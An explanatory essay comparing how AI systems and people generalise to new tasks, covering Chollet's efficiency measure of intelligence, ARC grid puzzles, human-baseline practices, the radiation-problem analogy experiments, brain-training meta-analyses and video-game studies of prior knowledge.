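# How AI generalisation beyond training compares with human transfer to new tasks

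## What is compared, and what makes the comparison fair

Generalisation means performing well on cases that were absent from a learner's training or practice. A child who has learned to add is generalising when she adds two numbers she has never seen together, and so is a spam filter when it catches a newly written message. Psychologists have long studied this ability in people and animals. In machine learning, where programs learn from data, the usual test since the 1950s has been to train a program on some examples and measure how well it does on others that were held back. For most of that time, researchers had little reason to compare human and machine results, because each program could do only one job. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, attempt almost any task that can be put into words, including many that their developers never thought of.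 Researchers can now give a person and a machine the same unfamiliar problem and compare their answers.

In *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, the written version of a keynote at the 2025 NeurIPS conference, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell discusses a puzzle made of coloured grids. The solver sees a few pairs of grids, works out the rule that turns each input into its output, and applies that rule to a new input. Nearly all the people who tried the puzzle thought the rule was about horizontal and vertical shapes, as its designer intended. They saw the grids in colour, while the AI models received them as rows of digits, with 8 standing for light blue, because the models did far worse with images. Anthropic's Claude stated much the same rule as the people. Google's Gemini stated a rule about the numerical values of the digits, which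 fitted the examples but produced a wrong grid for the new input. OpenAI's o3 stated a rule that did not fit the examples, but the grid it produced happened to be right.

A marker who looked only at the grids would have to conclude that o3 solved the puzzle. Both the people and the models had already learned from other sources before they attempted it. The people had spent their lives among things that stand up or lie down, and the models had been trained on far more text than anyone could read.

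### How a language model learns

Developers build a language model in stages, the first and largest of which is pretraining. The model is a network whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. In pretraining, it receives a stretch of text and predicts the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. A learning procedure then shifts the weights slightly to make the token that actually came next more probable. This process repeats an enormous number of times, over a large part of the public internet, books and computer code. Developers then train the model further on examples of good answers, and by reinforcement learning, in which the model tries actions and those that earn reward become more likely. The reward may come from people's ratings or from an automatic check, such as whether a piece of code runs.

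Pretraining affects how well a model does on later tasks. Mitchell cites a study in which GPT-4, a 2023 model, made more mistakes on a task whose correct answer was a string of words that rarely occurs in text than on an otherwise equivalent task with a more common answer.

A model's weights normally stay fixed after training. Many current systems learn only in training or "in-context", meaning from the text in front of them, according to *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind proposal for testing AI against human abilities. What such a model learns in one conversation is gone in the next unless other software saves it. Test-time adaptation means working out a new task while doing it, by reasoning, search, notes or further training. Much of it depends on the harness, the software that feeds the model observations, keeps its memory and carries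 out its actions.

Transfer is the effect of learning one task on performance in a different one. It is near when the tasks closely resemble each other and far when they share little on the surface. A case is out of distribution when it differs in kind from the data a system learned from, such as a photograph taken in fog for a program trained only on photographs from clear days. Contamination is the presence of test items, or close copies of them, in a model's training data. A learner's prior knowledge, or priors, is everything it brings to a task before the first attempt, whether innate, learned, or built in by a designer.

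Psychologists make a distinction similar to the one based on distributions. Thalmann and Schulz (2025), reviewing research on people and machines, separate generalisation within familiar features (a new face whose nose is a bit longer than the ones you know) from generalisation to a different kind of material. For instance, seven-month-old infants who have heard syllables in the pattern ABA recognise the pattern in new syllables. They add that AI training data has grown so large that it is hard to tell whether a system is generalising or drawing on experience, and that the same problem arises with human participants.

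### Four meanings of "no prior training"

The claim that a person or an AI system did a task "with no prior training" can mean any of four things, some much stronger than others.

| Claim | An adult | A pretrained language model |
|---|---|---|
| No innate or built-in knowledge | Fails. Even infants stare longer at an object that floats without support | Fails. The weights start out random, but engineers choose the network's structure and its way of learning |
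| No earlier exposure to the domain | Can pass if the experimenter invents the domain | Rarely passes, and outsiders can seldom check |
| No practice on this type of task | Often passes; the experimenter can ask, or recruit newcomers | Passes only if its developers did not train it on the format |
| No sight of this item | Passes if the items are new | Passes if the items are new or secret |

Every learner needs built-in assumptions. Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, cites the No Free Lunch theorem, which shows that all learning methods do equally well when averaged over every possible problem. A method that does better on the problems of our world must therefore assume something about that world. Chollet takes the human assumptions from the theory of Core Knowledge in developmental psychology, which lists four: that the world divides into objects which persist and act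 on contact, that some objects are agents with goals, that small numbers can be compared and added, and some elementary geometry. Mitchell cautions that psychologists still dispute whether people are born with these concepts or acquire them as babies. The dispute hardly matters for a comparison with adults, because every adult has them.

How much of an adult's knowledge is innate affects whether a model's pretraining should count as practice or, like evolution, as part of the starting equipment. Chollet expects the innate part to be small, because evolution can encode only a little in the genes, and only about features of the environment that stay stable for a very long time. He says that people acquire the large majority of their skills and knowledge during life. If one has to choose, pretraining therefore looks more like schooling than like evolution, since it includes facts that no genome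 contains, such as last year's tax rules.

Benchmark makers usually defend the weakest claim, that the learner never saw this item. Even when that is true, a model may have seen several close relatives of the item, and it can fill in the answer from those without the general ability that the item was meant to test. Mitchell calls this "approximate retrieval", a term borrowed from the computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati. People do it too, though they have much less to draw on. The machine-learning term "zero-shot" doesn't rule it out, because it means only that the prompt contained no worked examples.

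### Chollet's measure: skill set against what it cost

Chollet criticised AI researchers in 2019 for measuring skill, because developers can increase a program's skill by building in knowledge of the task or adding training data. His example is a lookup table that stores every situation it has met in a video game, along with a good response. In a new situation, it copies the response to the nearest stored one. With unlimited data the table plays well, but it gets no better at anything else. A real case was OpenAI Five, a program that played the video game Dota 2. It trained on the equivalent of 45,000 years of play and beat top human players, but within days of its public release, players who were not champions had found ways to beat it reliably.

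Chollet's 2019 paper describes four levels of generalisation, based on how far a system can get from what it knows. The lowest is no generalisation at all, as in a noughts-and-crosses program that has worked through every possible position. Local generalisation, or robustness, is coping with new points from a familiar distribution, as when a program that has learned cats and dogs from many photographs sorts a new photograph. Broad generalisation, or flexibility, is handling a whole category of tasks without further help, including situations that the makers could not foresee. A robot that can walk into any stranger's kitchen and make coffee would qualify. Extreme generalisation is handling entirely new tasks that share only abstract features with anything met before, and Chollet's only examples of it were humans and possibly some other animals. He was judging the systems of 2019, before GPT-3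 existed, and his levels can be useful even to someone who thinks AI has since moved up them.

A second distinction concerns who the situation must be new to. System-centric generalisation requires only that the system has not met it. Developer-aware generalisation requires that neither the system nor its developers have. If engineers study a kind of puzzle for a year and write a program that solves fresh examples, the program generalises only in the system-centric sense, because the engineers already knew that kind of puzzle and worked out how to solve it. Evolution is something like a developer for humans, and Chollet counts humans as capable of developer-aware generalisation because they handle situations that none of their ancestors faced.

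The definition that follows from all this is that intelligence is efficiency in acquiring skill, over a stated range of tasks, given the learner's priors, its experience and the difficulty of the generalisation. To make these into quantities Chollet uses algorithmic information theory, which measures the information in something by the length of the shortest program that produces it. Call the shortest program that does the task well enough the solution. Then, each as a share of the solution's length:

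- priors are the part of the solution that the learner's starting state already supplies;
- experience is the relevant and new information about the solution that practice offers, added up step by step;
- generalisation difficulty, in its developer-aware form, is what is still missing from the solution when one has both the learner's starting state and the shortest program that would have done perfectly in practice.

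For a single task, the score is then roughly

skill × generalisation difficulty ÷ (priors + experience)

and the full formula averages this over all the tasks in the range, weighting each by how much one values it and by how likely the learner is to get there.

Suppose, for example, that the solution to a new game is 1,000 bits long. The practice levels reveal 500 of those bits, and the other 500 matter only in the final test. Learner A is a program whose makers know games of this sort. It starts with 700 bits, of which practice would have taught it 300 anyway and leaves out the other 400. Learner B is a novice who starts with 100 bits, all of which practice leaves out. Both practise on the same levels and get the same test score.

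| | Learner A | Learner B |
|---|---|---|
| Priors | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| Experience | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Generalisation difficulty | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Difficulty ÷ (priors + experience) | 0.11 | 0.67 |

B comes out six times as high. Someone who had counted practice alone would have reached the opposite conclusion, because B had to take in two and a half times as much from the practice levels as A did. A's head start counts against it twice, once in the denominator as priors and once in the numerator, because a task is less of a leap for a learner who begins most of the way across. (The shares add up to 1 here because I chose them to be tidy; a slow learner who needs the same lesson several times would run up a larger total for experience.)

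Nobody can fill in such a table for a real person or a real model. No algorithm can find the shortest program for an arbitrary output, so the quantities can only be approximated, even in principle. A model's starting state is stored in a file, but no one can read off which of its billions of weights bear on the task, and a person's starting state isn't recorded at all. The split between priors and experience also depends on where we start counting. If we start at the first attempt at the task, a model's pretraining and a person's thirty years of life are both priors. If we start at birth, or at the start of training for a model, most of both becomes experience.

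Chollet concedes that fully quantifying prior knowledge would be "generally impractical", so he proposes a simpler rule of comparing only learners with similar priors and listing the priors that the test assumes. The grid puzzles of the ARC tests were designed around this rule. He also says that nobody should use such a test on AI systems with more extensive priors than it assumes, which would seem to rule out every large language model. Researchers test them on ARC anyway. I think they are right to, because the results are informative, but the models' scores no longer have the meaning that Chollet's argument gave them.

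Efficiency may also not be the right thing to measure. The dialogue *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) questions whether the broad everyday notion of intelligence reduces to efficiency, but accepts that efficient learning is surely one sign of intelligence. Chollet does not claim that his definition is the only correct one, and he grants that skill alone is the right measure when only the task matters. A hospital choosing a program to read scans has no reason to care how many scans the program needed to learn from, but the number matters to someone who wants to know how the program will handle a disease that appeared last month.

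### Performance and competence

A test result is evidence about an ability only if nothing else interfered. Psychologists distinguish competence, the underlying knowledge, from performance, the behaviour that a test records. In *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, Firestone (2020) argued that researchers comparing people with machines had neglected this distinction. Babies know something about gravity, as the staring experiments show, but they still drop their toys because their hands are clumsy. Ruling out such obstacles can also confirm a difference in competence. A chimpanzee may fail to speak because it has the wrong vocal tract, so researchers raised one, Nim Chimpsky, among people who taught him sign language. He learned some words and short phrases but never the grammar. Since his vocal tract could not explain this failure, it was safer to conclude that the ability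 was missing.

Firestone offers three ways to remove such obstacles, each with a case from machine vision.

One way to make the comparison fair is to give machines the same limits as people, such as the blurring caused by the eye. Researchers had found that changes to an image too small for people to notice could make a vision program mistake a cat for something else, and many took this as proof that machines see in an alien way. When a team passed the images through a model of the retina first and looked for changes that would still fool the program, the altered cat began to look like a dog to people too, at least at a glance.

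A comparison can also be made fairer by giving people the same limits as machines. Vision programs give confident labels such as "crossword puzzle" to some patterns that look like noise to us. The programs had to pick from a fixed list, so they could not answer "grey stripes on a swirl". When Zhou and Firestone made people choose from labels on the same list, people tended to agree with the machine more often than expected by chance.

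A fair test sometimes needs different materials for people and programs. People can recognise an object from a small patch of a photograph until the patch shrinks below a critical size, when they suddenly fail. Programs had seemed to decline gradually, but the patches used to test them came from experiments on people. When a program was tested on patches chosen for it, its performance also dropped suddenly.

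This reasoning could excuse any failure, so Firestone accepts an excuse only if it holds up in an experiment. The paper ends with a difference that Firestone judged to be deep. Nine vision networks could hardly learn to classify two shapes as the same or different, a task that people find trivial. A year later, Funke, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *Five points to check when comparing visual perception in humans and machines*, reported that feedback connections, which earlier researchers had thought necessary for such visual reasoning, might not be needed. Even Firestone's judgement therefore needed care, because the failure of nine networks doesn't show that a network built differently would also fail.

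Machines can also get the right answer without the ability a test is meant to measure, which is the main theme of Mitchell's critique of giving human tests to AI. A medical exam is a fair guide to a human candidate's ability because we know roughly what it takes for a human to pass. A machine may pass without that ability if it has a vast memory for similar questions or has picked up an accidental pattern in how the examiners write wrong answers. In psychologists' terms, a test that has construct validity for people may have none for machines.

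Mitchell's group set simple grid puzzles and asked for the rule as well as the answer. When people got the grid right, they stated the intended rule about 90 per cent of the time, compared with about 70 per cent for o3 and two other models. When the models worked from pictures, they sometimes stated the intended rule but got the grid wrong because they had miscounted its rows or columns. Judging the models by accuracy alone therefore underrated them on pictures, though it overrated them in the other format.

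Mitchell proposes testing AI with methods used to study animals and infants. Clever Hans, a horse in Germany in the early 1900s, tapped out correct answers to sums, and a board of experts declared the ability genuine. The psychologist Oscar Pfungst then found that Hans failed whenever the questioner did not know the answer or Hans could not see the questioner's face, which showed that he was reading expressions. Psychologists routinely use controls like these, alter the test items and examine errors closely, but Mitchell finds these practices rare in AI. Such checks can take years. Researchers offered a rival explanation in 2012 for evidence that infants prefer helpful characters, and a rebuttal followed in 2015. In 2024, seventeen years after the original paper, a study across 37 laboratories found no such preference. AI models go out of date much faster than that, which explains some of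 the impatience with careful work on them but does not make quick results more reliable.

### Setting the human standard

The human side of the comparison often gets much less attention than the machine side. *HumanVQA* (2026) audited the reports behind 101 tests of models that read images. Of these, 49 included a human baseline, which is the human result that a model's score is compared with. Only one stated a time limit for the people, and only one gave the screen resolution. Readers told that a model beat humans would usually want to know how long the humans had.

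Published guidance is consistent on the basics of a fair comparison. Burnell and colleagues say people and machines should get the same instructions, worked examples (if any), answer format and tools. Under *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological capabilities, developers should state how many people took part, their qualifications, how they were recruited, what resources they had, and any differences between their test and the model's. Developers with no human baseline should explain why.

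Giving models and people equal tools is difficult in practice. If a model can search the internet during a test of memory for historical events, the test measures searching instead, and Burnell and colleagues would at least give the human participants the same search engine. But they also think testers should judge the whole system, including its built-in tools, because that is what people will use. They acknowledge the drawback that a model's measured intelligence then depends on its harness. I don't see a way round this, so each result applies to a model together with its harness, or to a person together with the tools they had.

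People and machines also differ in memory and stamina. People tire and machines do not, which is one reason *A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance* warns against simply copying a machine's test for people. It adds that a driver looking out for pedestrians cannot set aside everything else they know about streets, while a program trained to spot pedestrians has learned nothing else. Firestone mentions game-playing programs that can see the whole map at once and react faster than any human hand, which makes a contest with them partly a test of reflexes.

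Incentives get the least attention. Firestone notes that psychologists who compare species reward their subjects differently, giving rats water, children stickers, and adults money or course credit. It is far from clear what would be comparable for a language model, which has no wage. The nearest equivalents are the goal in the prompt and whatever its training rewarded. Testers can, however, make sure that the people are trying. An hourly wage pays them for finishing the session whether or not their answers are any good, so a low human score on a dull test may reflect only boredom.

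The choice of items also affects the human score. For *Humanity's First Exam* (2026), a test of tasks that people should find easy, four people attempted each of 315 tasks using only pen and paper or a plain scratchpad. A single person got 80.3 per cent right. The designers then dropped every task that fewer than three of the four had solved and narrowed the set further, to 136 tasks, on which a single person got 90.8 per cent. This selection makes sense for finding out whether models fail at things people can do, but 90.8 per cent is not a fair measure of how well people do at tasks of this sort.

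When a test has no human baseline, readers tend to assume that people would score close to 100 per cent, which can be far too high. In *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines*, Ying, Collins and colleagues (2026) gave 117 participants samples from nine well-known AI tests, on matters such as moral judgement, irony and what other people believe. On average, participants agreed with the official answer 69.7 per cent of the time. On the task of telling supportive remarks from unsupportive ones, they agreed 45 per cent of the time, which is worse than random guessing. Disagreement is to be expected on such subjective matters, and the figures should not be applied to arithmetic. But a model that scored 95 per cent on such a test would have shown mainly that its answers match those of whoever wrote the answer key. *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* uses the term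 "anthropofabulation" for the general error of measuring other minds against an inflated picture of our own.

Scoring that is fair to both people and models has to start from how people actually respond. For subjective questions, Ying and colleagues propose comparing a model with the full distribution of human answers rather than a single answer key. They also distinguish human-level from human-like performance. A model that matches people's accuracy by a very different method is human-level but not human-like, while one that makes the same mistakes as people may be human-like even if it scores lower. Studies of generalisation usually measure whether a model is human-level. Knowing whether it is human-like helps predict where it will fail, because a model that succeeds for the same reasons as people is more likely to fail where they would.

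Proposals differ on which humans to compare AI systems with. Burnell and colleagues propose a representative sample of adults who have at least finished upper secondary school, and would report the percentage of them that a system outperforms. In *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026) propose giving each test item a level on a logarithmic scale, based on the share of the world's population that could get it right. If the base is 10, an item that one person in ten can solve is at level 1, and one that a person in a hundred can solve is at level 2. "Above human level" would then have a definite meaning for each ability that is the same for every test.

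No one has tested the world's population, so the authors estimate its success rate on each test item. They took items from school assessments such as PISA and TIMSS, from the ICAR reasoning tests and from two other sources. They gave a language model each item, the success rate of the people who took it and a description of those people, and had it estimate the rate for all of humanity, allowing for age, schooling, language and health. To check the method, they had models predict a whole sample's success rate from that of one subgroup, in cases where the true rate was known. On ICAR the average error was 3 to 4 percentage points, compared with nearly 7 for assuming that the whole sample does as well as the subgroup. On TIMSS, which covers many countries, the average error was 12 to 16 points. The models' estimates there correlated with the true rates at only about 0.5 to 0.7, compared with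 about 0.83 for the unadjusted subgroup rates. The adjustment therefore seems to have made the ordering of the items worse on the data that most resembled the world's population.

Romero and colleagues acknowledge that language models have Western biases and that the error grows with cultural distance. They also found that no single base suits every ability, because each step up the scale meant a far steeper drop in success for attention than for comprehension. For now the scale is a proposal with some promising results on one kind of test. Even a perfect version would establish only which humans AI is being compared with. Very few people can solve an item at level 3, perhaps because it takes a rare inference or because it takes a rare fact, which a model may well have read. Romero and colleagues try to distinguish these causes by rating knowledge and reasoning separately, and they find that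 current AI is at a higher level in knowledge than in the other abilities. The scale does not measure how much practice people or models needed to reach their level, the quantity Chollet put in the denominator.

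## How well people carry a solution from one problem to another

In 1901 the psychologists Edward Thorndike and Robert Woodworth had people guess the areas of rectangles over a thousand or more trials, telling them the true area after each guess. They also tested the same people on other shapes before and after the training. People improved most on shapes like those they had practised. They improved less on different shapes, and some did not improve on them at all. Accuracy varied even between neighbouring sizes. One person's typical error was 6.2 square centimetres for areas of 41 and 3.1 for areas of 42. That comparison uses only ten guesses at each size, but in four of the six series that Thorndike and Woodworth checked, such jumps were too large and frequent to be chance.

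Thorndike and Woodworth (1901) concluded that practice on one task probably improves another only where the two share "identical elements". For example, someone who learns that they tend to guess low when estimating the area of one shape can apply the same correction to any shape. Sala, Aksayli and colleagues (2019), in *Near and Far Transfer in Cognitive Training*, infer from this that near transfer should be common and far transfer rare. Analytic geometry should help with calculus because the two overlap, but there is no clear reason why Latin sentence structure should.

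The theory does not specify what counts as an element. If an abstract principle counts, two problems may share it while looking nothing alike, and a person who knows the principle still has to notice that it applies.

### The radiation problem

Gick and Holyoak (1980), in *Analogical Problem Solving*, tested how well people carry a solution from one problem to another, using a puzzle by the psychologist Karl Duncker. A doctor must treat a patient whose stomach tumour is inoperable. Rays strong enough to destroy the tumour would also destroy the healthy tissue in their path, and weaker rays would harm neither. The intended solution is to aim several weak rays from different directions so that they meet at the tumour.

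Some of the students first read a story about a general who wants to capture a fortress in the middle of a country. Many roads lead to the fortress, but they are all mined so that small groups can pass safely while a large force would set off the mines. The general splits the army into small groups and sends each down a different road so that they arrive together.

| What the students had | Solved the problem, fully or partly | Students |
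|---|---|---|
| No story | 8% | 50 |
| Fortress story and two irrelevant ones from memory, no hint | 20% | 15 |
| Fortress story alone from memory, no hint | 41% | 17 |
| Fortress story on the page, with a hint | 76% | 47 |
| Fortress story and two irrelevant ones from memory, with a hint | 92% | 12 |

The hint for the students who had memorised three stories was only that one of the stories might help, not which one or how. Both of these groups recalled about 33 of the fortress story's 43 points, so a difference in knowledge can't explain the gap between 20 and 92 per cent. The students without a hint had the knowledge but did not retrieve it when they needed it. A researcher who ran only the no-hint test might have concluded that students cannot see the analogy, or, after running only the other test, that they transfer solutions easily.

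The gap may be even wider than it looks. Two of the three students who succeeded without a hint gave partial answers and said they had not thought of using the stories, so perhaps only one in fifteen made the connection. But the groups were tiny, and the experimenters had presented the stories as a memory test, which Gick and Holyoak point out may have led students to store the details instead of the general idea. Students who read the story partway through working on the problem were no more likely to notice the connection than those who read it beforehand. In the first group, 35 per cent solved the problem after reading the story but before any hint, compared with 41 per cent in the second.

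Besides failing to notice that an earlier solution is relevant, people can fail to apply it when prompted. About a quarter of the students who memorised only the fortress story never found the solution, even after a hint. The success rate with a hint fell from 76 to 49 per cent when the story was about a parade, in which the general split his troops in the same way but to solve a different problem. In another experiment, only 41 per cent of the 22 students who worked out the general's manoeuvre themselves went on to solve the radiation problem, although the instructions suggested using the first problem.

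Bauernschmidt, in *Analogical problem solving and prospective memory*, repeated the comparison and again found that a hint made a significant difference. Gick and Holyoak (1983), in *Schema induction and analogical transfer*, predicted that people would also transfer more if they drew a general principle from concrete examples. Catrambone and Holyoak (1989) found that transfer rose with the quality of the principle people drew from two stories. They also note that beginners in statistics or programming often use one worked example as a guide to the next problem when both come from the same field.

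*Emergence is Overrated* (2026) uses these experiments to argue that people who demand analogical reasoning of AI are setting an exceptionally high standard. It also cites a 1991 study in which people often failed to transfer a mathematical procedure even when the experimenters told them which numbers corresponded, and it attributes the failures to a lack of domain knowledge. The argument is convincing for unprompted transfer but weaker for transfer after a hint, since most students who were given a hint could use the analogy.

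### Nine kinds of distance

"Far" can mean several things at once. Barnett and Ceci (2002), in *When and where do we apply what we learn?*, describe nine dimensions along which transfer can vary. Three concern what a person transfers:

- the learned skill, which may be a fixed procedure or a broad principle;
- the change in performance, such as greater speed, fewer errors or a better choice of method;
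- the memory demands, or how much the person has to recall and recognise unaided.

The other six concern the context: the field of knowledge, the place, the time that has passed, the purpose of the activity, whether other people are involved, and the modality, such as writing or speech.

The radiation experiment tested far transfer on only some of these dimensions. The field changed from warfare to medicine and the purpose from memorising to solving, but the students did everything on paper in a single session. The hint changed none of this, but it reduced the demands on memory. Since so many students missed a connection within the hour, people seem unlikely to apply a school lesson at work ten years later, although they may have practised that lesson for years, while these students had three minutes with the story.

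Barnett and Ceci conclude that estimating a single effect size for far transfer is a mistake, but researchers on brain training have done so.

### Brain training, chess and music lessons

Brain-training programs have people practise a general mental ability, usually working memory, which holds information in mind while a person uses it. Their promoters expect the benefits to spread to reasoning and schoolwork, and advocates of chess and music lessons often make the same claim. Sala and colleagues pooled many earlier meta-analyses, which are statistical summaries of many studies. The effect size, g, is how much more the trained group improved than the control group, in standard deviations. A g of 0.12 would move a person from the 50th percentile to about the 55th.

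An active control group does another engaging, demanding activity, so it should get the same boost as the trained group from expecting to improve. A passive group doesn't get this boost.

| Training and what it was tested on | g, all control groups (samples) | g, active control groups only (samples) |
|---|---|---|
| Working memory, on other memory tasks (near) | 0.30 (99) | 0.24 (62) |
| Working memory, on reasoning, language and so on (far) | 0.12 (119) | 0.03 (70) |
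| Music lessons (far) | 0.19 (36) | 0.03 (18) |
| Chess lessons (far) | 0.13 (9) | 0.05 (3) |
| Action video games, in adults (far) | 0.08 (32) | 0.10 (25) |

Under the stricter comparison, near transfer mostly remains but far transfer mostly disappears. The exception is action games, where Sala and colleagues attribute the remaining effect to publication bias, the tendency of journals to print positive results. After they corrected for it, the effect was −0.01. The typical study had about 20 people per group, but reliably detecting a realistic effect would take about 175, so a few impressive results were bound to occur by chance. *The cognitive and academic benefits of Cogmed* (Aksayli, Sala and Gobet, 2019) found near-zero far transfer across 50 studies of Cogmed, a commercial program.

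Gobet and Sala, in *Cognitive training*, state that "Far-transfer effects do not exist." A group of 48 researchers in the field had argued that kinds of training differ and should be judged separately. Gobet and Sala reply that this hypothesis failed, because the results vary no more than would be expected from small samples. If so, a single figure for transfer is legitimate, at least for cognitive training.

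The corrected figures agree partly because of the method, though. Where a first test gave no sign of an effect, Sala and colleagues generally chose the corrected estimate closest to zero. The fall from 0.12 to 0.03 for working memory doesn't depend on this rule, because it comes before any correction. The chess result is weak because it rests on three studies. The effect of music training is still disputed. *Near and far transfer: Is music special?* reanalyses the data from a later meta-analysis by Sala and Gobet and reports a significant effect. It criticises the earlier analysis for leaving out near-transfer results for the music groups but not for the active control groups.

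### What the laboratory may miss

These trials cover a small part of Barnett and Ceci's framework. Researchers gave people a short course in a general ability and tested them as soon as it ended. The results are strong evidence against the idea that any mental exercise strengthens the mind in general. They provide much less evidence about whether someone who learns what a percentage is can then use the idea in shops, elections and medical leaflets.

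Thalmann and Schulz offer an explanation that fits both. They propose that transfer depends on whether two tasks can use the same mental representations, and that using the same mental process is not enough. A flute player who takes up the piano already understands musical notes, whereas someone who has practised remembering digits has nothing comparable to use in a reasoning test. This is close to Thorndike and Woodworth's view that transfer depends on the elements two tasks share, except that the shared elements are now mental representations.

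Critics of the sceptical reading say that researchers have looked for transfer in the wrong place. *Efficiency and Innovation in Transfer* reports that some scholars find hardly any evidence of transfer, while others think it is everywhere if you know where to look. Ordinary conversation is one such place, since people constantly understand sentences they have never heard. The students in the radiation experiment relied on years of schooling to understand the problem, but the results could not show the effect of that schooling because every group had it.

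One of those students said he got the answer from everyday life, from an advertisement about a company that mends expensive light bulbs by aiming lasers from all sides to fuse the broken filament without harming the glass. He had also read the fortress story and could explain how it matched, so it is unclear which one gave him the idea. An experimenter can count only transfer from material in the experiment.

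Another possibility is that earlier learning mostly makes later learning faster. The school superintendents described in *Efficiency and Innovation in Transfer* wanted students to "learn for themselves" after leaving school. Thorndike and Woodworth measured ability at a single test, and conceded that this could miss training that didn't raise ability but might still help people improve faster afterwards. The meta-analyses share this limitation. Testing the idea requires counting how many fewer attempts a task takes after an earlier one has been learned, as researchers have done with lever puzzles.

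### Do people generalise out of distribution?

Some people who write about AI go further than the psychologists and say that people almost never generalise beyond what they have learned. In their view, people who seem to do so are applying a concept they were taught, which makes a strange case familiar, and an individual arrives at a really new concept only a few times in a lifetime.

This is plausible as a description of daily life, and the radiation results support part of it. Most students did not find the solution until someone told them where to look, and teachers and colleagues give hints like that all the time. There is also evidence that people cling to simple rules. Thalmann and Schulz describe an experiment in which people and rats learned two ways of sorting stimuli, one of which no simple rule could capture. On new stimuli, the rats did about equally well with both, but the people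 got substantially worse with the complicated one.

People can sometimes carry what they have learned over to new problems. In one experiment that Thalmann and Schulz review, participants learned to sort sets of three bars by whether their lengths rose steadily, and then applied the same distinction to the brightness of circles. In another, people practised a steadily rising pattern of rewards and a repeating one separately, and could then handle the sum of the two on the first trial. This transfer is modest and the relations are simple, but the participants had no training on the new cases.

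To test the claim on people or language models, a researcher has to say beforehand which cases count as outside their distribution. Otherwise the claim is impossible to refute, because a defender could attribute any success to a concept the person or model already had. Here, a defender could say that these people already had the concepts of "rising" and "repeating", so the new cases were within their distribution.

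*LLM Generality is a Timeline Crux*, a 2024 post, points out that people are not fully general reasoners either, at least without tools. Noughts and crosses in seven dimensions is easy to define, but hardly anyone could play it in their head. The post suggests that tasks outside the human distribution should not count when judging whether AI is general. Models would then not be marked down for failing where people also fail, but the judgement would also leave out any task on which a model generalises and people cannot.

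### Language models with and without the hint

In *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2022) gave GPT-3 the radiation problem, first alone and then with the fortress story. GPT-3 explained the analogy correctly and, when asked, matched the general to the doctor and the army to the rays. The researchers called this a preliminary, qualitative evaluation, and it has no success rate to compare with the students' 76 per cent.

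The radiation problem had been in print for decades, often with its solution, before anyone trained a language model. This contamination is serious because a model that solves the problem without a hint may have used the analogy or may simply have repeated an answer from its training data. Gick and Holyoak could ask their students whether they already knew the solution, and they discarded the data of those who did. Asking a model is much less reliable. Success on the original problem is therefore almost no evidence of unprompted transfer in a model, though a failure would still be informative.

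*Can LLMs Help Improve Analogical Reasoning For Strategic Decisions?* (2025) reduces this difficulty by using the radiation story as the source of the analogy, so that knowing its solution doesn't give away the answer to the new problem. Without a hint, GPT-4 reported using the radiation story in none of the 15 cases where it was the right analogy, and people reported using it in 3 of 48. People also reported using it in 4 of 59 cases where it was the wrong analogy, so their 3 correct reports may have been guesses. These results don't show a difference between GPT-4 and people, because at the human rate GPT-4 would still have scored zero out of 15 nearly four times in ten. GPT-4 dates from 2023, so the result shouldn't be assumed to hold for the models of 2026.

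Models may already use the source of an analogy better than people do when the task supplies it. In *Assessing the Effect of Cross-Domain Mapping on Creativity* (2026), people and language models produced ideas by borrowing from an unrelated domain. The first author rated 1,400 of the ideas from 1, for copying only an outward feature such as a colour, to 5, for carrying over how something works. The models tended to borrow mechanisms, while people tended to borrow appearances. These ratings depend on one person's judgement and cover only the use of a source that has already been chosen, a stage at which Gick and Holyoak's students did well. Testing whether a model notices an analogy unprompted would require new pairs of stories that share a hidden structure and have solutions that appear nowhere in its training data.

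## Video games: how much prior knowledge a first attempt uses

The story experiments scored each student once, on whether they found the answer. A video game records every move, so a researcher can also see how fast a player learns. People and programs can play the same game, and the researcher can change its graphics without changing its rules. These advantages made old Atari games a common test of learning speed in the 2010s.

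The machines in these tests were reinforcement-learning programs, the best known of which was the deep Q-network (DQN), which estimates how much reward each possible action will bring. It starts by pressing buttons more or less at random and corrects its estimates after each result. Tsividis, Loula and colleagues (2021) report in *Human-Level Reinforcement Learning through Theory-Based Modeling, Exploration, and Planning* that people became competent at an Atari game within a few minutes, while such programs needed tens or even hundreds of hours of play. These are hours of game time, which a computer can run through much faster than a person can.

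Programs that seemed to have mastered a game often failed when its layout or rules changed slightly. NYU's *Why AI Still Can’t Beat a New Video Game* repeats this criticism in 2026, adding that a change of colours can be enough to make them fail. But in the Atari comparison, the adults started with a great deal of prior knowledge and the programs with almost none.

### One game, redrawn to hide what people know

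Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, measured how much prior knowledge helps people play a new game. They began with a small game in which a robot has to reach a princess. Forty people finished it in just under a minute, with about 3,000 inputs, although nobody had told them the goal or which figure they controlled. Another forty played the same game with meaningless textures in place of the pictures, and took about 2 minutes and 6,500 inputs. A reinforcement-learning program needed about 4 million inputs for either version.

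The main experiment used a larger game in which the player collects a key and takes it to a door, climbing ladders and avoiding spikes and an angry pink creature. A different group of 120 people played each version.

| Version of the game | Average time (minutes) | Average deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.8 | 3.3 |
| Ladders look normal but need an unusual sequence of keys | 3.6 | 6 |
| Meanings hidden: plain coloured blocks replace objects and ladders | 4.3 | 11.1 |
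| Usable surfaces hidden: similar textures fill the empty space | 4.7 | 10.7 |
| Meanings reversed: for example, enemies look like coins | 6.1 | 13.7 |
| Usable surfaces hidden, and no two platforms or ladders look alike | 7.6 | 14.8 |
| Meanings hidden, and decoy blocks conceal which things are objects | 7.7 | 20.2 |
| Meanings, objects, usable surfaces and similarities all hidden | 20 | 40 |

In the original game, nearly everyone fetched the key before going to the door. When the key and door were plain blocks, only 42 of the 120 players reached the key first. The 20-minute average probably understates how hard the last version was, because many people gave up before finishing, and Dubey and colleagues had to raise the pay from $1 to $2.25 to keep the rest. Many players said they could finish only by memorising the route.

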